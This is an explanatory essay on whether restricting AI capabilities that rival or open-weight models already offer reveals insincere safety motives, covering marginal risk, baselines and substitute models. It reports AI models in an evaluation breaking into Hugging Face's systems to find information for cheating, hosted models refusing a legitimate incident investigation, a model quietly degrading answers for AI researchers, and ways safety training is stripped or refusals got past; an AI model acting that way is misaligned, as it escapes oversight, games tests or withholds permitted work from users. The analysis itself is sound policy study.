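# Restricting AI capabilities that are already available elsewhere as a test of safety motives

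## What the test claims

AI companies sometimes withhold a model, or some of its capabilities, for safety reasons, arguing that malicious users could use it to break into computer systems or make weapons. Governments occasionally impose the same kind of limit on a company that does not want it. Critics commonly reply that if older or rival models can do the same thing, safety does not justify the restriction, and the real reason must be commercial advantage or a wish to control who gets the technology. This test of motive is attractive because outsiders can rarely see a company's internal discussions but can often try its competitors' products.

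Critics applied the test often in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a selected group of organisations. The company feared the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc, then reported that publicly available models could reproduce much of the flaw-finding Anthropic had demonstrated. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported the critics' conclusion that Anthropic was fearmongering for attention.

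### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capability is available elsewhere.
2. So the restriction prevents little harm.
3. A developer moved by safety would see this and would not restrict.
4. So another motive is likelier.

A critic could check the first two steps without knowing anything about the developer. Both depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The last two steps concern what the company's leaders believed and wanted.

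Most of the test's problems arise when it infers a developer's motives from the availability of a capability elsewhere. That availability is evidence against the developer's good faith only if the developer knew of it or had good reason to suspect it. A company that overrates its own model, or never ran the comparison, can restrict something that is already widely available and sincerely believe its own explanation. The third step also assumes that someone who cares about safety has no reason to restrict a capability once others offer it, which is a substantial claim that needs its own defence. The word "likelier" in the last step implies a comparison, so even if safety explains a restriction badly, some other motive has to explain it better.

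People can also accept that a restricted capability is available elsewhere without concluding that the safety motive is insincere. On June 12, 2026, after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's protections, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the capability was "widely available from other models", and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This applied the first step of the test to a government. Anthropic attributed the order to a misunderstanding, however, and did not accuse the officials of bad faith. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the same administration, did consider their motives. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026)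 that Ball could not tell whether the order was part of a legal campaign against one company or came from extreme hawkishness about national security, in which case the officials were sincere and at worst mistaken.

### Open weights, hosted access and safeguards

What "available elsewhere" means depends on how people access a model. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Gomes (2026) stresses in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can run and retrain such a model on their own machines without continuing to depend on a central provider. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the provider can monitor, limit or withdraw the service.

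Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they also filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious patterns of use, and check who holds an account. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the filters, monitoring and account checks, and can easily remove the trained refusals. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that removing them can take a few dozen training examples and only minutes.

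Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. It took as few as ten examples and cost less than $0.20. In its June statement, Anthropic conceded that probably no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round safeguards. It aimed instead to make successful attacks narrow or expensive, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect the attacks that got through and shut them down. Once someone has downloaded a model to their own computer, the developer can't detect and stop attacks this way or recall the file.

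The open-weight models that critics cite are permanently available and nobody supervises their use, whereas a rival sets the terms of access to its hosted model and may withdraw it by next month. The everyday version of the argument tends to treat these two kinds of availability as the same.

### How developers restrict

The bluntest restriction is not releasing a model at all. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Many models spend some time unreleased, and outsiders may not know they exist.

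A developer can instead release a model to selected users. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if their organisation was on an "allow-list". A footnote in the system card says that Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require any of these restrictions, which is partly why people asked about the motive for them.

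The mildest form of restriction leaves the model open to everyone and blocks certain topics. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it passes requests about certain matters in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic has kept the arrangement, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes one current model under two names, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that pass a vetting process.

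These forms overlap, and policy researchers tend to arrange them on a scale. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, narrows access as the risk of the capability rises. Its scale runs from "promote access", which can include releasing the weights, through "manage access" to "deny by default", where only a select few defenders get the model. Critics who apply the test are usually objecting to a developer's place on such a scale. That place matters because a block on one topic withholds far less than a refusal to release, so less needs to be available elsewhere before the restriction looks pointless.

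### Safety, competition and control

A developer has a sincere safety motive if it believes the restriction reduces harm and would not have imposed the restriction without that belief. It has a competitive motive if it aims to gain revenue, reputation or a lead over rivals through the restriction. It has a control motive if it aims to decide who may hold a capability because of the power this gives. A stated reason is a pretext if it did not cause the decision.

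Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made the second and third accusations in a single podcast appearance. He called the Mythos release "fear-based marketing", a charge about reputation and sales. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him as saying that some people have long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". That charge is about power, and it could be true of someone who made no money from AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, made a mostly competitive accusation of "regulatory capture", which means bending public rules to a company's own advantage.

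Some restrictions fit more than one of these motives so well that the motive can't be inferred from the restriction alone. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Fable 5 originally gave degraded answers to people trying to build cutting-edge AI. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic had imposed this limit discreetly and dropped it within days of launch. A developer might impose such a limit because it sincerely wants to slow the spread of powerful AI to careless builders, because it wants fewer competitors, or both.

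A company could also have a motive other than these three. The Financial Times, citing several people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If that were the only reason, safety would be a pretext, but it would be covering for a shortage of machines rather than a scheme against anybody. The fourth step of the argument is only that "another motive" is more likely, but critics who reach it often immediately assume the most damning one.

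### Sincere, justified, unmixed

Arguments about restrictions mix together at least three questions. Does the restriction have a sincere safety motive? Is it justified, meaning that it prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks, whatever the motive? And is safety the only motive?

A restriction can be useless even when the people who impose it are sincere about their reasons. In the 1990s the US government limited the export of strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Many of the officials surely believed this would keep a dangerous tool from hostile states and criminals. But foreign programmers could write equivalent software, and copies crossed borders easily. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, cited this episode in June 2026 as an example of software export limits that generally failed. The failure shows that the policy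 was poor, but not that the officials were lying about why they wanted it.

A restriction can also reduce harm without a safety motive. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and it is a cheap way to copy much of what the stronger model can do. Gomes lists it among the main threats that governance of open-weight models has to deal with. If a developer blocks distillation purely to protect its sales, the block may well reduce harm anyway, because a copy would run without the original provider's filters and monitoring, and its maker might put the weights online permanently.

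The question about unmixed motives is the least useful of the three, though people probably argue about it the most in public. Companies like good publicity, and Anthropic's leaders could have welcomed the headlines about Mythos Preview. If they would still have released the model to everyone had they thought it harmless, the restriction was sincere and its motives were mixed. A harder case is a company whose leaders believe a model is dangerous but would have kept it scarce anyway because scarcity helps sales. They are telling the truth about the danger, but safety did not decide the matter, so under the definition above they had no sincere safety motive.

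Evidence that a capability exists elsewhere counts directly against the claim that restricting it is justified. It bears on the developer's sincerity only through what the developer knew and believed, and it is almost no help in determining whether other motives were also present. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier with David Lie, separates these questions better than most. Schneier and Lie mention that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with cheaper public models, and they complain that the company released too little data for anyone to judge its decision. Yet they also write that "by all appearances the company is trying to act responsibly". Their main objection is that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first.

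### Why the motive matters

Withholding a model can keep a dangerous tool from attackers, but it can also reserve a valuable one for a few companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that got Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, before almost anyone else. Starting with companies like these makes sense for defence, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects many people, but they are also among the richest and most powerful companies in the world. Schneier and Lie point out that if the programme misses something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say. They want independent audits, and access for academic researchers and specialists in fields such as medical devices.

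The stakes are larger between countries. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, downloadable models are one of the few ways to run capable AI without routing data through a foreign company. Limits on these models make people more dependent on foreign companies or push them towards unsupervised channels. Governments as well as developers control who gets access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes an effective duopoly of the United States and China over closed models, and mentions that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos.

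Good faith does not prevent any of this. In TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, Altman spoke of people "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they feel a need to protect the world. He disagreed with them, but he was describing sincere believers, and sincere believers can still have exclusive control of a powerful tool. A developer that passed the test of motive would still owe the public an explanation of who gets the model and who decides.

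Misjudging motives still does harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, warns against giving unrestricted access to every new capability, and equally against using worry about the most advanced systems to justify locking down ones that pose little risk. Such lockdowns become more likely if the public takes every safety claim at face value. But if critics treat every restriction on a capability available elsewhere as a fraud, a developer with a dangerous model has a reason to release it to look honest.

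## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Critics who call a restriction pointless are making a claim about marginal risk, which is the difference between the estimated harm people would do if the developer released the model and the estimated harm they would do if it did not. The world without the release is the baseline, and people have to decide what it includes: search engines and textbooks, the AI of a few years ago, or everything rival companies offer today. The same model can look dangerous against one of these baselines and harmless against another.

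### Marginal does not mean small

Absolute risk is the total harm to expect from a kind of misuse, whatever its causes. A model can add a great deal to a low total, or nothing to one that was already very high. The word "marginal" obscures this because in everyday English it also means "small". Researchers who published a framework for assessing marginal risk in 2024 had to explain afterward that they were making a comparison, not calling the risk low.

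Stating marginal risk as a percentage causes a similar confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if deaths from heart attacks and shark attacks both rose by 5%, the rise in heart attacks would kill far more people, so it recommends absolute units, such as additional deaths. Severity matters too, since ten more successful frauds are not comparable to ten more successful attacks on hospitals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its assessment of misuse on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity, and splits it into the harm that would happen without AI and the harm that AI adds.

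Estimates of absolute risk are very uncertain because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a comparison can still be meaningful when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. For example, a researcher can compare two tools by giving each to a different group of people and setting both groups the same task, without knowing how many terrorists there are in the world.

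### The 2024 framework, step by step

The framework that readers misunderstood comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapts its six steps from threat analysis in computer security and applies them to several cases, including automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of a similar skill.

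The first step is threat identification, in which the analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and what resources they have. For vulnerability detection, Kapoor and colleagues listed individual hackers, small groups and attackers working for states. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that companies' risk thresholds often don't make clear whether the assumed attacker is a novice or an expert.

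The next two steps, existing risk and existing defences, describe the world without open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues noted that attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of odd input to see what breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Attackers also have a built-in advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The existing defences that Kapoor and colleagues pointed to include layered security, which stops one flaw from exposing a whole system, and bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. Defenders can also run the same search tools before attackers do.

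The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only in the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open-weight model. They also showed the same flawed code to ChatGPT, a hosted model, and Llama 2, an open-weight one, and both found the flaw. The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, but a request to find flaws in code may look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote the code.

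In the fifth step, the analyst considers how easily defences could adapt. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. In the sixth, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

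They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low, but the framework does not always support openness. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk, because anyone could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and many such models could run on a phone.

The conclusion about vulnerability detection dates from February 2024 and depended on several assumptions. After one of them had become doubtful, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first to try to keep another one true.

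### What researchers had measured, and what they have measured since

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to review seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. A 2023 study of spear phishing (scam emails tailored to their victims) described the threat clearly and showed that language models could write the emails, but did not examine whether the emails would get past spam filters and operating system protections. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that such gaps did not make the studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk to society.

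This finding is out of date, and critics should not cite it as current evidence. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model directly with other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the result on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On this test, the release added little to what people could already download. But the best models also scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the marginal risk was low when the capability in general circulation was already high.

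Researchers have also become more systematic about estimating the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts break a misuse scenario into parameters and use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate what each would be without language models. They then estimate how much risk language models add. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They also observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

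### From judging a release to judging a restriction

Kapoor and colleagues designed the framework to assess whether releasing an open-weight model adds risk. Critics of restrictions want to know whether withholding a model prevents harm. Both questions require the same calculation, the difference in risk between releasing the model and withholding it.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to break into company networks. With existing tools, 20 of them (2%) succeed. With a new model, 30 (3%) would succeed, so withholding the model prevents ten successful attacks. If a rival then releases an equally capable model, 30 attackers succeed whatever the first developer does, and withholding its model no longer prevents any attacks. This assumes that the rival's model can fully replace the first developer's for every attacker, which is often doubtful.

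The restriction's benefit also depends on timing. If the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over a year and the rival's model appears halfway through, the restriction prevents five successful attacks in the first six months and none afterwards. A critic who runs the comparison in December will correctly find that the restriction no longer helps, but that comparison leaves out the five attacks it prevented earlier in the year.

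The calculation of marginal risk is the same when critics judge a restriction, but missing evidence has a different significance. If nobody has measured the marginal risk of a release, nobody has shown that the release would be harmful, but it does not follow that withholding the model prevents nothing. To establish that, a critic needs positive evidence that the likely misusers could do as well with something else.

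The framework also leaves out much of what determines whether a restriction is justified. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, or count the opportunity cost of not releasing. Researchers, companies and defenders lose those benefits when they go without the model. If a restriction prevents no harm, even a small loss to them makes it a bad idea. If it prevents ten attacks, someone has to decide whether that justifies the loss, and they need more than the marginal risk to do so.

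Judging a developer's motives for a restriction requires different evidence again, because it depends on the developer's own estimate of marginal risk at the time. The framework has no step for establishing what a developer believed, though it does require analysts to state their assumptions. If a developer recorded its assumptions before deciding, outsiders could check them, including which baseline it used. Two honest developers with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions if one compares its model with a world without AI and the other with its rivals' latest products.

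### The moving baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. For example, five models could come out in turn, each raising the success rate of the same 1,000 attackers by one percentage point.

| Release | Success rate afterwards | Successes added to the previous best model's | Successes added to the original tools' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 4% | 10 | 20 |
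| Third | 5% | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth | 6% | 10 | 40 |
| Fifth | 7% | 10 | 50 |

Each developer could report that its release had added only ten successes, but together the releases raised the total from 20 to 70. If an increase of ten was acceptable, every release was acceptable when judged on its own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, warns that increases in risk from successive open-weight releases can add up to a substantial total, even if each one appears acceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call judging each open-weight release against the previous ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They think comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but they object to making that the only comparison and also recommend measuring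 against what people can do without AI.

Others have attacked the whole idea. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* calls it "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". Williams and colleagues make a similar point more gently, finding it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Some industries do compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline can't get worse. Across the five AI releases, risk rises because each developer allows itself a small increase, which the next one treats as normal. This drift comes from models that go beyond what is already available. A sixth model that only matched the fifth would leave the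 success rate at 7%, and the objection gives no reason to think that withholding it would help.

Marginal risk is harder to judge when developers count models that rivals have not released yet. Suppose two developers each hold an unreleased model that would raise the success rate of attacks from 2% to 3%. Each expects the other to release and concludes that its own release would add nothing. Both release, ten more attacks succeed, and neither developer accepts any responsibility. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could all behave recklessly in this way, partly because each expects the others to. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Every mine owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but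 some courts would hold them all liable.

### The reply, and three baselines compared

Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that a fixed one doesn't measure what a restriction can still change. Once five open-weight models have raised the success rate to 7%, nobody can recall them, so withholding an equally capable sixth model can't lower the rate to 2%. Measured against a 2% baseline, withholding it would appear to prevent 50 attacks that will happen anyway. OpenAI's safety policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, includes similar reasoning about how a rival's unprotected model would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

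I think the reply is right about a single decision and the objection is right about the trend.

 

The choice of baseline therefore depends on what someone wants to find out. The table compares two possible sixth models against three common baselines. The fixed-past-year baseline is the year of the first release, when the best model gave a success rate of 3%.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Successes added by a model that matches today's best (7%) | Successes added by a model one point better (8%) |
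|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 50 | 60 |
| Best model of a fixed past year | 3% | 40 | 50 |
| Today's best available model | 7% | 0 | 10 |

A baseline without AI shows how much AI has changed the danger in total, which a government needs to know when it decides how much to spend on defences. Researchers often estimate this change with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. This baseline is little help in judging any one company's decision, because it attributes to each new model everything that earlier models already made possible. It is also getting harder to measure now that ordinary search engines give AI-written answers.

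Using the best model of a fixed past year as the baseline is a compromise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the technology of 2023 as an example of a fixed reference point. A fixed baseline keeps gradual increases in risk visible, but the choice of year is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could pick one that makes its model look safer. Old tests can also be hard to repeat because companies regularly retire their hosted models, though anyone who kept a copy of an old open-weight model can still run it. Defences change too, so an attack that worked in 2023 may fail against software that has since been patched.

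Today's best available model is the right baseline for deciding whether one restriction still prevents harm, and critics use it when they argue against restricting capabilities that are already available elsewhere. But this baseline can make a dangerous situation look normal. Tse and colleagues, for instance, recommend lighter checks for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. If the frontier keeps rising, a model that would have needed the strictest checks one year could qualify for the lightest a few years later without becoming any less dangerous. Tse and colleagues do advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

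A capability available today through a hosted model may not stay available. If a developer publishes its model's weights because a rival's hosted model already gives attackers a 3% success rate, the marginal risk that day may be zero. But if the rival later withdraws its model or improves its safeguards, the published weights keep the success rate at 3% when it could have fallen back to 2%.

Developers often don't state which of these baselines they are using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found their safety policies inconsistent on this point and recommended that they specify the baseline. When they don't, a critic who shows that a rival's model can do the same thing may be refuting a claim the developer never made. If the developer is measuring from a world without AI and the critic from the best model available, the developer can be right that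 its model is dangerous and the critic can also be right that withholding it achieves nothing.

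## When another model counts as a substitute

Another model or tool is a substitute for a given person if it lets them do the same task well enough, at a cost they can afford. A capability is matched if the relevant people already have a substitute. A claim that a capability is available elsewhere is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can get it and what they can do with it. For example, a rival's model can match a capability for an intelligence agency but not for a hospital's two-person IT department.

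*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of which groups a restriction slows down, also defines substitutes separately for each group and capability. For example, one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided or getting a patch installed.

### The task and the person

How well one model replaces another depends heavily on the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, in which a model earns credit for each step towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, made by Z.AI. But it never ran code of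 its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On this evidence, Kimi K3 might replace a leading model for someone who only wants to confirm that a flaw is real, but not for someone who wants to take over a computer.

The user's skill affects what counts as "well enough". The two institutes also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 11 on average. An experienced intruder might carry on by hand from there, but a novice would be stuck.

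*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by their knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, as well as their skill. A lone expert who has a year to work needs a different substitute from a well-funded gang with little time.

People can also rely on the skills of others. Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organisations as well equipped as a developer, and warn against considering any tier in isolation. A professional team can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and put the altered copy online for ordinary users to download. Evidence about what experts can do to a model may therefore also apply to novices, if somebody publishes the altered model and novices can run it.

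Reliability also affects whether a model counts as a substitute. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true chance of success is one in ten and attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds seven times in ten has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

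Whether this difference matters depends on the consequences of failure. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail nine times unnoticed, but an intruder in a live network may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The security company Irregular ran different tests on its own copy of Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the strongest closed models are further ahead in keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks than in basic knowledge. Open-weight models are therefore probably closer substitutes on short tasks than on long ones.

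### Price, permission and date

A model that costs less to run is a cheaper substitute only if it can do the same job. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model didn't get nearly as far, so those costs aren't for the same result. On shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's model cost $0.28, which made DeepSeek's model a cheap substitute for those tasks. Hardware requirements also vary widely. Commey notes that the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, while the larger one needs a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes.

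Test scores usually measure what a model can do, which may be more than it will do for a member of the public. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Safeguards can also make a model less useful to legitimate customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports in a footnote that Claude Fable 5 fell back in 35% of the tasks on a software engineering test, which may have lowered its score.

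Legal restrictions limit companies much more than criminals such as ransomware gangs, who will ignore them. A bank may be able to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines but not use Z.AI's hosted service because, as a commentator told longform.social, Chinese companies may have to cooperate with government requests for data. The weights of Kimi K3 also came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

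Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announced it, when hosted access began, when the weights came out, and when the group in question could actually use it. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights eleven days later. In 2019 OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 and let selected security partners use the model first. During those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was a possible substitute for those partners but not for anyone who needed the weights.

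### Five hard cases

**A rival's hosted model that is just as capable is no substitute for an attacker if it refuses the harmful task.** Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The two are about equally good on such tasks when GPT-5.5 answers the request. When it refuses, it is a substitute only if the attacker can easily get round the refusals, so a critic needs evidence about how well the safeguards hold.

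A critic could also argue that if the rival's safeguards hold, the first developer should have released its own model with similar safeguards. That may be a good argument for a milder restriction. But it only works if attackers can't get the harmful capability from the rival, so the critic can't also claim that attackers already have it.

**Running a large open-weight model takes specialised hardware.** Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and for efficiency Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Commey concludes that "downloadable" and "usable" remain far apart for people without such equipment. However, the chipmaker AMD (2026) got the model working on eight of its accelerators the day the weights came out. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which easily fits in the combined memory of those eight chips. AMD checked the set-up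 with 1,319 school mathematics problems and made no claims about speed, so its test doesn't show how well eight chips would handle a long cyberattack.

Most individuals could not obtain eight such chips, but a large company or a well-funded criminal group could. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* made a similar point about a possible open-weight equivalent of Mythos. At a rough guess, it said, running one would take around a hundred Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, so many more people could download the model than run it.

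People without the chips can pay a hosting provider to run Kimi K3. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), and NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial service under its own terms. A provider can cut these customers off, but they can then try another, which is impossible when only one company has the weights.

Well-resourced attackers can therefore use Kimi K3 as a substitute on the tasks it does well, but it is a less dependable substitute for everyone else. This difference may not last, because running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

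**A small model succeeds only inside an expert's scaffold.** A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and search procedures around a model, and it can greatly affect the model's performance. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become highly unstable if the scaffold fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. When an expert gets a small model to match a restricted one, the substitute consists of the model, the scaffold and whatever the expert contributed. If the scaffold works unattended and the expert publishes it, novices can copy it for free and may have a match for the restricted capability within days. If the expert had to choose which code to examine and separate real flaws from false alarms, novices still can't do the task.

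Testers can also underestimate a model by using too plain a scaffold. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them, which a determined attacker might do.

**A comparable model expected in three months** is not a substitute yet, but it limits how long a restriction can be useful, though its arrival is only a forecast. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported in June that open-weight models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos. In July, Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading models. By August, Axios was describing GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. AISI had warned that the past gap between open-weight and closed models could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

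Suppose the comparable model is equally likely to arrive in three months or in a year. The restriction then lasts seven and a half months on average before a substitute appears. A critic who dismisses it as a three-month delay ignores more than half of that time.

If a state has stolen or built an equivalent model but ordinary users don't have one, restricting the original does not take the capability away from the state. Commey concludes that if the state can do the same things either way, the restriction is worthwhile only if preventing misuse by others and avoiding the risks of an irreversible release outweigh what defenders lose by going without the model.

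Whether another model counts as a substitute depends partly on whom the developer said it was worried about. Proof that a hostile government already has an equivalent model undermines the case for keeping the model from that government, but it is irrelevant if the developer was worried about ordinary criminals. Outsiders will rarely have such proof, and the developer may not either, because governments don't disclose which models they have stolen.

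### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main online library of open-weight models. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

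The hosted models were not substitutes for GLM-5.2 for this task and this user, even though some scored higher on capability tests. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The case is weak evidence for anything broader. It does not show how often hosted models refuse such work, or whether the providers would have lifted the block if the team had asked and waited. It shows that GLM-5.2 was good enough to read these logs, but not that it is as capable as the models that refused. Hugging Face also has hardware and AI expertise that a typical victim lacks.

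Above all, the incident does not show attackers using a publicly available substitute. Hugging Face did not know at first what was behind the intrusion, but OpenAI later explained that its own models had broken in during an evaluation, looking for information that would help them cheat. Commey adds that the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. The public could not have used it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves.

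### Hosted rivals and open-weight models as evidence

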